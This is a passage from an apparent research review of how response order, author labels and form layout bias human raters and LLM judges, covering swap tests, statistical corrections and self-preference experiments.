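| Rater | First position ranked best | Last position ranked best |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-4o, reading people's transcripts | 33.8% | 15.0% |
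| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 44.9% | 7.2% |

People and GPT-4o favored opposite positions, and GPT-4o's preference was much stronger. The second row is the fairer comparison because GPT-4o ranked the same conversations as people did. However, people had taken part in those conversations in separate panels, while GPT-4o read them one after another in a single long prompt.

### Position bias in LLM judges

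*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 LLM judges on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages, showing each pair in both orders. The judges chose a winner or a tie on each of five criteria: relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The table shows seven of the judges and the average for all 12. It covers only comparisons with a readable verdict in both orders, and the last column is the remainder after subtracting the other three.

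| Judge | Consistent | First slot both times | Second slot both times | Tie-related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.1% | 45.7% | 3.5% | 19.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.7% | 34.0% | 7.5% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.0% | 22.1% | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68.1% | 4.9% | 5.7% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5 | 83.2% | 1.0% | 6.1% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.4% | 2.2% | 3.3% | 7.1% |
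| Average of all 12 | 64.8% | 15.0% | 4.2% | 16.0% |

On average, the judges kept their verdict in 64.8% of comparisons. They chose the first slot in both orders 15.0% of the time and the second slot in both orders 4.2% of the time. Repeat noise would make those two figures about equal, so it can't explain the 10.8-point difference. The published position scores imply that when a verdict changed between a tie and a win, the win went to the first slot about two thirds of the time.

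The average depends heavily on a few weak judges. Three small models, including the two at the top of the table, often gave verdicts that the researchers' software couldn't read. Without them, the average consistency rises to 73.4%, and the two position figures become 9.0% and 3.9%. The five judges that agreed best with human preferences favoured neither slot by much overall. Of these, GPT-5 had the largest lean, towards the second slot.

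A judge can show little overall preference for either slot and still change many verdicts when the order is swapped. Qwen3 32B favoured the two slots almost equally but changed nearly a third of its verdicts. Mikhailov and colleagues ran each order only once, so some of those changes may be random variation between runs, and others may be order effects that differ from pair to pair. Easy comparisons can also inflate consistency. Human annotators called 94.6% of the safety comparisons a tie, and a judge that finds both responses harmless in both orders counts as consistent without having made a difficult choice.

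Zhang and colleagues found the opposite bias when three judges, run at temperature zero, compared summaries of news articles. The table counts only the pairs whose verdict changed after the swap. Its last column shows how often the first of two equally good summaries would win, ignoring ties, based on Zhang and colleagues' estimates of the order effect.

| Judge | First slot both times | Second slot both times | Other changes | First slot's chance if quality is equal |
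|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 | 1% |

On close pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts depended almost entirely on position. DeepSeek-V4-Flash probably leaned slightly towards the second slot. If the pairs are independent, a split as uneven as its 68 to 38 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call it effectively unaffected by position, because the plausible range for its order effect includes zero.

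A larger dataset also shows judges favouring the second response. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026), three judges chose between the responses in 27,734 pairs, each shown in one random order. GPT-5.1 picked the second response in 53.1% of pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 61.2% and Gemini 3 Flash in 52.1%.

Without a swap, we can't tell from these figures which verdicts depended on order, but we can calculate the minimum share that did. If a model picks the second slot in a share $s$ of forced choices in random order, then the share of pairs where it would pick the second slot in both orders, minus the share where it would pick the first slot in both, must be $2s - 1$. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would therefore pick the second slot in both orders on at least 22% of pairs in a full swap test. The minimum is about 6% for GPT-5.1 and 4%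 for Gemini 3 Flash. The study also reports that people chose the second response 50% of the time, but that figure comes from shuffling pairs that people had already judged, so it doesn't test human position bias.

### Why the favoured position varies

The same judge can favour different positions in different studies. GPT-4o-mini tended to favour the first response in PRIMEAPE and the second in BayesJudge. Yagubyan also reports a tendency to favour the first, on 21 of 29 questions, but this is weaker evidence because the paper uses the label "A" both for a particular response and for whichever response came first.

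Which slot a judge favours, and how strongly, depends on both the judge and the task. In PRIMEAPE, the judges saw the same pairs and prompts, yet some strongly favoured the first slot and GPT-5 slightly favoured the second. This difference must come from the models, presumably from their training. On a scale from −1 (always the second slot) to +1 (always the first), the average lean was 0.20 when the criterion was relevance and 0.06 when it was naturalness. The average lean was also higher in English, Norwegian and Spanish (about 0.2) than in Hindi, Yoruba and French (below 0.1), although the responses also differed between languages.

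A language model could favor the first or the second response for at least two reasons. It reads its prompt as one sequence, so it may give more weight to text near the beginning or near the end. It also has to end its answer with a label such as "A" or "B", and it may be more likely to write one of them whatever the responses contain. Which tendency is stronger could depend on the model's training and on the prompt's length and layout.

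A swap test usually can't separate these habits, because whichever response comes first also gets the label "A". An experiment could separate them by sometimes labeling the first response "B". The option to declare a tie might matter too. Wedgwood and colleagues' judges had to choose a winner, so they may have chosen by position when they had no preference.

None of these studies directly tested why order affects ratings. Kirk and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o favoured early transcripts because it read them in sequence, and that people slightly favoured transcripts on the right because of how readers of left-to-right languages spread their attention. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the response people read last may make a stronger impression. These explanations are plausible, but anyone using a judge would still need to run a swap test on their own task and prompt.

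### Correcting for order

The simplest correction is to have the judge compare the two responses in both orders and record a tie if the winner changes. This is easy to explain, and no recorded win depends on order. But it treats a judge that slightly prefers A the same as one that has no preference. For a judge like Claude Haiku 4.5 on news summaries, it would turn most comparisons into ties and make a good model and a mediocre one look nearly equal.

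Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how much information is lost when conflicting verdicts are counted as a tie. A language model assigns a probability to each possible verdict before it writes one. Suppose a judge gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and a 45% chance when B comes first. Its written verdicts are A and then B, which count as a tie. The average of the probabilities is 67.5%, which still favours A.

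On RewardBench, where a tie earns half a point, Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.7% when the researchers combined its written verdicts from the two orders and 73.1% when they averaged its probabilities across the orders before picking a winner. On MT-Bench, the same change raised the score from 57.5% to 78.1%. The whole gain came from pairs that received different verdicts in the two orders, so it would be smaller for a judge whose verdicts changed less often with the order.

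Picking a winner from conflicting verdicts raised the average squared error on RewardBench from 0.240 to 0.265, because some of those winners were wrong. When Wang, Zhang and Choi kept the averaged preference as a number instead of turning it into a win, accuracy stayed at about 73% and the error fell to between 0.21 and 0.22.

In the model above, averaging both orders always identifies the better response, because the average exceeds 50% exactly when $d$ is positive. This also works when the order effect differs from pair to pair. The main drawbacks are that averaging requires twice as many judgments and distorts the measure of how much better one response is. Suppose $b$ is 2, A is better than B by 1, and B is better than C by 1. After averaging, A beats B 61% of the time instead of 73%, and A beats C 74% of the time instead of 88%.

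That distortion is a problem for leaderboards that use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a score and predicts wins from the difference between two scores. In the example, the averaged win rates put A 0.45 above B and B 0.45 above C, so A should be 0.90 above C. But the averaged win rate for A against C implies a difference of 1.05, so no set of scores can fit all three results. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates a separate order effect $b$ for each judge together with the scores, so that the scores no longer include it.

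This method can estimate the order effect without showing every pair in both orders. Suppose A beats B when A comes first, B beats C when B comes first, and C beats A when C comes first, each with a logit of 0.5. No quality ranking could produce all three results on its own. If each logit is the quality difference between the two responses plus an order effect $b$, the quality differences add up to zero across the three comparisons. That leaves $3b = 1.5$, so $b = 0.5$.

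Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 LLM judges, with responses shown in both orders. To test DIAL, the correction for order, they kept the verdicts of five order-sensitive judges, with only 5% of the comparisons reversed. A ranking that ignored order then predicted human preferences much worse, while DIAL's predictions remained stable, even after the researchers added eight artificial judges that chose purely by position. Zhang and colleagues also found that accounting for order improved their model's predictions. Without an order term, the probability the model typically assigned to held-out verdicts on news summaries was about 12% lower.

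Fitting the order effect requires stronger assumptions than averaging does. DIAL gives each judge a single order effect, although PRIMEAPE's results suggest that the effect changes with the criterion. DIAL also doesn't handle ties, which are left to future work. It scores whole models, so it can correct a leaderboard but can't determine which response should have won a particular comparison. The estimate can also become unstable if a judge almost always chooses the response in the same position.

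None of these corrections can recover a preference from a judge that chooses purely by position. Removing the order effect also does not bring a judge's preferences closer to people's. DIAL uses a separate set of human comparisons to do that.

### Rating a response alone or beside a rival

Swapping changes where the rival response appears, but showing a rival at all may also change the rating. When judges pick a winner between answers they scored almost equally, Yagubyan attributes the choice to the forced format, which can turn a weak or nonexistent preference into a verdict. But the scores are also whole numbers, so two good answers may both get a 9 even if one is slightly better, and the difference may be visible only when they appear together. About 13.6% of the repeated pairwise verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that question. Yagubyan shuffled the order between runs, so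 order may account for some of these changes.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* seems to offer similar evidence about human raters. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. The researchers take this to support the idea that comparisons reveal finer differences than scores do.

However, their way of combining answers could produce many such preferences by chance. They averaged the three most similar answers for each pair. Suppose every annotator chose at random between "Response 1 is slightly better" and "Response 2 is slightly better". Three annotators would all agree 25% of the time. Among four, at least three would agree 62.5% of the time, and among five, at least three always would. The annotators also saw both responses while scoring, so the study compares scores with choices and doesn't test whether seeing a second response changes a score.

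Wang, Zhang and Choi compared separate and side-by-side presentation of the same responses. The table shows how often each judge agreed with RewardBench's correct answers, using whichever prompt worked better for that judge. The side-by-side results average both orders.

| Judge | Scoring each response alone | Comparing them side by side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 74.2% |
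| Prometheus 2 7B | 75.2% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 72.1% | 63.9% |

Seeing a competing response helped the strongest judge and hurt the three smaller ones. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that a judge must be fairly capable to use the extra context. Two long responses are harder to keep track of than one, and their order can also influence the judge.

GPT-4o's gain from comparing responses side by side depended partly on how the researchers calculated its separate scores. The table uses a weighted average of all the scores GPT-4o might have given. When the researchers used only its most likely score, 17% of pairs tied, and the gain grew from 2.5 to 4.6 points. Anyone who compares the two formats using whole-number scores may therefore attribute an improvement to seeing the rival response when finer scores would also have provided it.

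These results concern accuracy and don't show how a rival changes a response's score. To measure that, raters could score the same response alone, beside a weak rival and beside a strong one, with the order random each time. If raters judge by contrast, the response should score lowest beside the strong rival. If its score is lower than when rated alone, but by the same amount beside either rival, that would suggest raters become harsher whenever they have something to compare.

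## Experiments that change the claimed author

A researcher can swap the names above two responses while leaving the responses in place. Studies of this kind with human raters mostly compare the labels "human" and "AI". Studies of LLM judges also use the names of particular models, or tell the judge that it wrote the response.

### Separating the label from the text

A full experiment shows some raters no author label, some the true label and some a false one. True labels alone aren't enough, because the label and the text then change together. Suppose a rater's score is the quality of the text plus an amount that depends on the label. Let $H$ and $A$ be the quality of a human text and an AI text, and let $h$ and $a$ be what the labels "human" and "AI" add. The human text's lead over the AI text is

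$$G_{\text{true}} = (H + h) - (A + a), \qquad G_{\text{false}} = (H + a) - (A + h)$$

As with swapped positions, averaging the two leads gives the difference in quality, $H - A$, and halving the difference between them gives the effect of the label, $h - a$.

The text and its label can affect trust in opposite directions. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), people trusted health information written by an LLM more than information written by a person, regardless of the label. They also trusted information labelled as a professional's more than information labelled as an AI's. If the study had used only true labels, the LLM's text would have carried the less trusted label, and the study might have found little difference in trust.

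### Passages by Queneau and GPT-4

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, ran the full design on 556 people and 13 LLM judges. The human texts came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one dull incident on a bus in 99 styles. The study used 30 of these in English translation. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each from a plain account of the incident and a short instruction, such as to rewrite it as science fiction.

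Raters had to choose which version better matched the named style. Each person compared five pairs and saw only one kind of labelling. The true labels were "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", and the false labels swapped them. The table shows how often raters chose GPT-4's version. The last three rows come from follow-up experiments with models only.

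| Raters and labels | No label | True labels | False labels | False minus true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, original labels | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Models, original labels | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| Models, "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" | 49.7% | 39.6% | 62.7% | 23.1 points |
| The same neutral labels at temperature zero | 50.5% | 37.4% | 61.2% | 23.8 points |
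| Models, "an award-winning AI" and "a human" | 49.5% | 41.0% | 60.6% | 19.6 points |

The headline figures of 13.7 points for people and 34.3 for models compare true labels with false ones, which present GPT-4's version as human-written and Queneau's as AI-written. The shifts from the unlabelled condition are about half as large. True labels lowered the rate at which people chose GPT-4's version by 7.5 points, and false labels raised it by 6.2. For models, the shifts were 19.6 points down and 14.7 points up. These smaller figures are more useful for deciding whether to show authors' names in a rating task, since the usual alternative to a true label is no label.

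Even the smaller shifts combine the effects of two labels, because whenever one text was labeled as human-written, the other was labeled as AI-written. The experiment therefore can't show whether raters marked down the text labeled as AI or marked up the one labeled as human. The published intervals are also somewhat too narrow, because they treat every choice as independent even though each person made five choices and each model judged each pair three times.

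Haverals and Martin describe the effects in the follow-up experiments as similar in size to the original. But neutral labels cut the gap by a third, so the wording of the original labels probably matters. Nearly all of the reduction came from the condition with true labels, where models chose GPT-4's version 39.6% of the time instead of 29.8%. Perhaps Queneau's book was in the models' training data, and his name influenced them more when it appeared above text they recognized as his. The human participants never saw the neutral labels, so nobody knows how much of their 13.7-point gap came from the famous name. About 69% of them had not known the book before.

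In a second experiment, 14 models compared Queneau's texts with versions written by each of the same 14 models. The gap between true and false labels was 25.8 points, and 32.5% of verdicts flipped when the labels were swapped. This implies that about 29% of verdicts moved towards the text with the human label and only about 3% moved away from it. Noise between repeated runs can't explain such an uneven split on its own.

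The judges' explanations changed along with their verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented words, such as "astrohelicoptering", as real science fiction when his text was labeled as human-written, but criticized them as a distraction from the story when it was labeled as AI-written. A developer who read only one of these explanations would find a plausible literary argument and no sign that the label had influenced it.

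One of the 30 styles is the lipogram, which avoids a chosen letter, here "e", so anyone can check whether a text follows the rule. Queneau's version in translation never uses the letter, while GPT-4's uses it nine times. Models chose GPT-4's faulty version in 11 of 38 runs with true labels and 23 of 36 with false ones. People chose it 12 times out of 31 with true labels and 6 out of 33 with false ones, but with so few people that drop could be chance. If raters used labels only for what they couldn't check, the labels should have mattered little here. However, the models may have been unable to check, because language models are often poor at spotting individual letters.

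### A study of short fiction that found no clear effect

*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable effect of author labels on people's ratings of short fiction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two stories of about 200 words, and each participant read one. The author line named either "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer" or "Claude, an AI system specialized in creative writing", or was missing. Participants rated the story's creativity and originality, how much they enjoyed it and whether they would recommend it, all from 1 to 7.

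| Author line | People | Average of the four ratings | Typical estimate of writing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| J. Taylor | 77 | 4.72 | 148 minutes |
| Claude | 83 | 4.52 | 6 minutes |
| None | 94 | 4.37 | 75 minutes |

The stories labelled as human scored 0.20 points higher than those labelled as AI, with a 95% interval from about −0.24 to 0.64. The unlabelled stories scored lowest, although Todasco and Cesare had predicted they would fall in the middle. None of these differences was statistically significant.

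The label did change how long people thought the story took to write. Their estimates were more than 20 times as long for J. Taylor as for Claude. People who gave longer estimates also enjoyed the story more, even among those who saw the AI label. Todasco and Cesare see this as support for the idea that readers take effort as a sign of quality, but enjoying a story may instead lead readers to assume it took longer to write.

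The average may hide different reactions. People who disliked AI were less willing to recommend the story when it carried the AI label, while for people who liked AI the difference disappeared. Todasco and Cesare excluded 43 of the original 300 participants because they couldn't say who the author was supposed to be. This exclusion could distort the comparison. In the group that read one of the stories under J. Taylor's name, 27% failed the check, compared with 12% elsewhere, so the people who remained were no longer a purely random group.

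### Why the two studies differ

The most likely explanation is sample size. A simple model makes it possible to compare a choice between two texts with a rating of one. Suppose a rater's impression of any text varies with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the rater picks the text that leaves the better impression. Let $q$ be GPT-4's average advantage in quality, and let $L$ be the advantage of a human label over an AI label. The probability of choosing GPT-4's version is then

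$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{q-L}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right) \text{ with true labels}, \qquad \Phi\!\left(\frac{q+L}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right) \text{ with false labels}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The percentages for people in the Queneau experiment, 47.8% and 61.5%, imply that $L$ is about a quarter of $\sigma$. For the models, $L$ is about 0.63 of $\sigma$.

The two studies don't contradict each other. The ratings in Todasco and Cesare's study had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation would be 0.35 points, which their interval easily includes. With about 80 people per label, a comparison of two groups would detect an effect of that size only about one time in three. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 250 people per label.

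The rating format probably matters too. Some people rate more generously than others, which adds noise when each person rates only one story. Having the same person choose between two texts removes this difference. Side-by-side labels are also harder to miss, and they encourage the rater to compare a human with an AI.

However, single ratings can reveal a label effect when there are enough of them. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) collected 407 short essays and stories. Some writers had worked alone, some had used ChatGPT to edit, and some had let it write the first draft. Another 786 people each rated six of the pieces from 1 to 5 stars. About half of these raters were told truthfully how much ChatGPT had contributed, and the rest were told nothing about its role. Both groups rated the same pieces.

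Raters gave both essays and stories lower ratings when they learned that ChatGPT had written the first draft. Learning that it had only edited the text lowered ratings of stories but did not clearly lower those of essays. Learning that a person had written the piece alone made no significant difference. Among raters who knew little about ChatGPT, disclosing an AI draft lowered ratings by 0.39 stars for essays and 0.28 for stories. Among raters who were confident in their own writing, it lowered them by 0.32 stars for essays and 0.26 for stories.

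In some cases, disclosure also made raters disagree more about the same piece, most clearly for essays drafted by ChatGPT. The share of ChatGPT-drafted essays among the top-rated 10% fell significantly. The ranking of stories hardly changed, although their average ratings also dropped.

Li and colleagues found a clear effect on stories, so genre doesn't explain why Todasco and Cesare found so little. But the label in Li and colleagues' study may have influenced raters more strongly. Raters read that a paid worker had let ChatGPT write the draft, and they also had to decide whether to recommend that worker for a bonus. Some may have lowered their ratings because they thought the worker deserved less credit, even if they thought the text was just as good.

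*Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024), an older study, found a large effect on much more ordinary writing. Crowdworkers chose between human texts and texts by ChatGPT, Claude or Llama. The table shows how often they chose the human text.

| Task | No label | True labels | False labels | True minus false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing an encyclopaedia entry | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% | 33.2 points |
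| Summarising a news article | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% | 37.3 points |
| Writing a persuasive text | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% | 32.1 points |

Zhu and colleagues report that labels raised the preference for human text by over 30% in two of the tasks, but this is a relative increase. True labels added about 15 or 16 percentage points in each task. The unlabelled condition is an imperfect baseline because the workers first had to guess which text was human and may have had that guess in mind when they chose. The last column avoids this problem because it compares only the two labelled conditions.

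### Are people or LLM judges more affected?

Haverals and Martin conclude that models are 2.5 times as biased as people. Both groups saw the same pairs and labels, which strengthens the comparison, and all 13 models showed a larger effect than the average of 13.7 points for people. But the crowdworkers in the study by Zhu and colleagues moved by 32 to 37 points, about as much as those models and more than models with neutral labels. The size of the effect in people therefore varies with the experiment. The crowdworkers judged different texts and answered different questions, so their result doesn't show that people are as easily influenced as models in general.

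*Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports the opposite ranking, with source labels biasing people more than LLMs when both judged fallacies in arguments. The people also rated the commenter who made the argument overall. The average rating was 3.91 for a commenter labelled as human, 3.15 for one labelled as AI and 3.11 for one with no label. The gap between human and AI looks like a bonus for the human label, because the AI label did no worse than no label. Todasco and Cesare's averages are in the same order, though that could be due to chance. These studies don't support calling every such gap a "penalty" for AI.

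The size of the effect also depends on the model. In the Queneau experiment, it was nearly four times as large for GPT-3.5 Turbo as for Llama 4 Maverick on the standardised scale that Haverals and Martin used. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so their average is weak evidence about the judges that developers use now.

### Labels that name a particular model

A label can also name one AI system instead of another. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write a short blog post on ten topics. The models then voted for the best post on each topic and scored all 30 posts from 0 to 10 for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. They did this with no labels, true labels and two arrangements of false labels. The table shows how often each model voted for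 its own post.

| Judge | No labels | True labels | A false label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 46.7% | 60.0% | 18.5% (as Gemini) |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 44.7% | 25.8% (as Gemini) |
| Gemini | 45.3% | 11.3% | 51.4% (as Claude) |

Without labels, each judge voted for its own post more often than the 33% expected from random voting. This looks like self-preference, an LLM judge's tendency to favour its own output or text it is told is its own. But Gemini nearly stopped voting for its own posts when labels identified them as its own, and voted for them again when they were labelled as Claude's. With true labels, all three judges voted for Claude's posts most often, between 54% and 60% of the time.

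Saraf and colleagues write that judges favoured posts they believed to be their own, but the results fit better with judges responding to each model's reputation. Claude's votes for its own posts stayed at 54.2% when the posts carried ChatGPT's name and fell sharply only when they carried Gemini's. Whichever model was judging, the "Claude" label raised a post's share of votes and the "Gemini" label lowered it.

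The labels changed votes by up to 50 percentage points but quality scores by no more than 12, or 1.2 points out of 10. Voting for a single winner can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in votes. Ten topics is a small sample. Each false arrangement also changed all three names at once, so a post could gain votes because a rival had received a worse name.

Models have strong preferences among AI brands even when they have no response to judge. In *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their AI assistant recommendations, while other companies' models named it in 15%. These preferences are likely to affect the rating when a judge sees a model's name.

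### Telling a judge that a response is its own

When Claude favours a text labelled "Claude", it might be favouring itself or a name it thinks well of. An experiment can separate these explanations by changing which model the judge is told it is, while keeping the names in the task the same. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models rated the safety of medical chatbots built on different companies' models. Some were told their true identity and others a false one. A GPT model told its true identity rated the GPT chatbot 4.61 and the Claude chatbot 4.36. When told a false identity, it rated them 4.50 and 4.66. The chatbots' names and reputations hadn't changed, so reputation can't explain the reversal.

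A Gemini model showed both a preference for itself and the influence of Claude's reputation, which seems to have been stronger. Even under its true identity, the model rated its own company's chatbot below Claude, 3.96 to 4.10. Under a false identity, the gap widened to 3.72 against 4.09. However, these models rated descriptions of chatbots rather than responses.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used no names, only the labels "your own selection" and "another language model". To remove the judges' writing style from the material, they had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, such as descriptions of characters and events, and repeat the task 30 times. The judges then scored the resulting 300 sets from 1 to 7 on four criteria, including originality and coherence.

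In the first experiment, the sets had no labels. Kimi K2.6 scored its own sets 1.09 points higher than other models' sets, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own 0.90 points lower. Most other judges also rated Kimi's sets highly, so these gaps alone don't measure self-preference. After adjusting for the quality of each model's sets and the strictness of each judge, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points. That figure leaves out two judges that gave nearly every set the same scores. With all ten judges, the average is 0.18 points, but there is no significant average effect in a version of the analysis that lets self-preference differ between judges. Self-preference varied widely between judges in that version, so an average near zero doesn't mean no judge favours itself.

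In the second experiment, Chae and colleagues added the labels. For each judge, they found 40 pairs of sets that the judge had scored almost equally, with one set chosen by the judge and the other by another model. The judge then rated every set individually under each label. Sets scored 0.43 points higher on average when labelled as the judge's own than when labelled as another model's, and which model had actually chosen them made no measurable difference. The table shows the change from the unlabelled scores for five of the judges and the average change for all ten.

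| Judge | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |
| Average of all ten | +0.15 | −0.28 | 0.43 |

All ten judges scored responses higher when they were labeled "own" than when they were labeled "other". On average, about two thirds of the gap came from lower scores under the "other" label and one third from higher scores under the "own" label. Since neither label named a model, brand reputation can't explain the result.

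The effect was smaller on real writing. The same models wrote 90 research proposals, and another model rewrote them all in a uniform style. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. Simple self-preference would have raised all three scores. Perhaps judges associate their own ideas with being original but hard to carry out, but Chae and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

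Chae and colleagues connect their results to self-recognition, the idea that a judge favours its own text because it can tell that the text is its own. Because the labels name an author, the judge doesn't have to work out who wrote the text. The result therefore shows how a judge treats text labelled as its own, but not whether it can recognise its own text without a label.

### The same document under different filenames

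The average effect of a label may be a poor guide to its effect on any one document. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to score the quality of writing from 0 to 10. The author label was part of the filename, as in "Document_from_Claude.md". Popov had written the four documents himself, so no judge could favour them for being in its own style. Each judge scored every document 152 times under each of six filenames.

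On average, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored documents with its own name 0.10 points below the same documents with a rival model's name. That small average conceals large effects in opposite directions:

| Document | Own name minus rival names |
|---|---|
| Exam answer in economics | +0.75 |
| Teaching assignment | −0.09 |
| Article on Welsh chess | −0.49 |
| Extract from a book | −0.56 |

The published 95% interval for the average, −0.14 to −0.06, describes the uncertainty for these four documents only. Treating them as a sample of possible documents widens the interval to about −1.1 to 0.9, so the experiment can't show whether Claude Sonnet 5.5 generally favours or penalises its own name.

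Popov therefore ran a second experiment with 90 texts, in which three models each wrote on the same 30 topics. The table shows how much a judge prefers its own model family's texts when they are unlabeled and, separately, how its ratings of those texts change when the label names that family instead of a rival. The last column compares labels that name AI models with labels that name people.

| Judge | Own family's text, no label | Own name instead of a rival's | AI name instead of a person's |
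|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 | −0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 | −0.13 |

Two of Popov's three judges favoured their own family's writing even without a label, after an adjustment for how strict each judge was and how well each model wrote. Naming the family made much less difference. Chae and colleagues found the reverse, possibly because the tasks differed. Popov's judges read prose, which a model may like because it writes that way itself, while Chae and colleagues' judges saw ready-made sentences. A filename is also a weaker hint than the words "your own selection", because the judge has to notice the name and know that it belongs to its own family.

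All three judges scored texts with a person's name slightly higher than texts with an AI's. A difference of 0.11 points out of 10 can decide many close comparisons, because GPT-6.1 Sol's repeated scores for one document have a standard deviation of only about 0.15. If it scored two equally good texts, one with each kind of name, and the higher score won, the text with the person's name would win about 70% of the time. Swapping the names would then change a text's chance of winning by about 40 percentage points, more than the 34-point gap for models in the Queneau experiment.

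No single correction would remove the effect. In the second experiment, only about 18% of the variation due to labels was consistent across topics for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the rest depended on which text carried the label. For the other two judges, the consistent share was just over 60%.

The label's effect can also depend on how the judge receives the document. Popov's main experiments put the filename in the prompt along with the text. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then gave the exam answer 3.56 with no label and 4.25 with Claude's name. When the judge opened the document as an uploaded file, it gave 4.77 with no label and 4.49 with Claude's name, so the label lowered the score instead of raising it. This check used only one document and one judge.

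### People and the names of AI models

No one appears to have published a version of Saraf and colleagues' experiment with human raters. Some of the human studies name GPT-4 or Claude in their labels, but the alternative label is always a human author, so these studies can't show whether annotators would rate a response higher if it were attributed to a famous AI model rather than an obscure one.

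Such an experiment would be easy to design. Everyone would see the same responses, but each person would see them labeled with one of several model names or with the words "an AI model". Researchers would ask beforehand what each person thought of each company. Some answers should be easy to check and others hard, to show whether people rely on reputation only when they can't easily check. The main obstacle is the number of people needed. If a famous name raised single ratings by a tenth of a standard deviation, detecting the difference 80% of the time would take about 1,600 people per label.

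## Experiments that change the instructions

Labels should change when new instructions change the criterion, but not when they change only how it is presented. The layout of a rating form can change what a label means even if its definition stays the same, although layout seems to be only presentation.

### One question before another

*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier experiment in which people labelled tweets as hate speech or offensive language. The percentage of tweets given each label depended on the layout of the form.

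| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Hate speech first | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Offensive language first | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

*Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022) describes a design in which 1,007 people each labelled 20 tweets. On the single screen, they picked the category that fitted best. When hate speech came first, they saw the question about offensive language only if they answered "no". When offensive language came first, they saw the question about hate speech only if they answered "yes".

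These follow-up rules probably explain much of the difference. Suppose someone argues in a politely worded tweet that an ethnic group should lose the right to vote. An annotator might find the tweet hateful but not offensive. If the question about offensive language comes first, the annotator answers "no" and never sees the question about hate speech. In that layout, a tweet has to be both offensive and hateful to count as hate speech. The share of tweets labelled "neither" was 8 or 9 percentage points higher there than in the other two layouts.

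The rules also let an annotator who wants to finish quickly skip a question by answering "yes" when hate speech comes first, or "no" when offensive language comes first. *The Science of Data Collection* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) describes evidence that some survey respondents deliberately give wrong answers to shorten a survey. Doing so here would raise the share of hate speech labels when hate speech comes first and lower it when offensive language does. The stricter definition would have the same effect, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

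In the experiment, the order of the tweets influenced labels more than the layout did. Annotators who started with less hateful tweets labelled 51% of the tweets in the middle of the range as hate speech, while those who started with more hateful ones labelled 33%. The experiment used only 20 tweets, so either effect could be quite different on other material.

### Models trained on labels from five layouts

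Kern and colleagues then ran a larger experiment without follow-up rules. They randomly assigned 917 people to five layouts, asked both questions about every tweet, and collected three labels for each of the 3,000 tweets in every layout.

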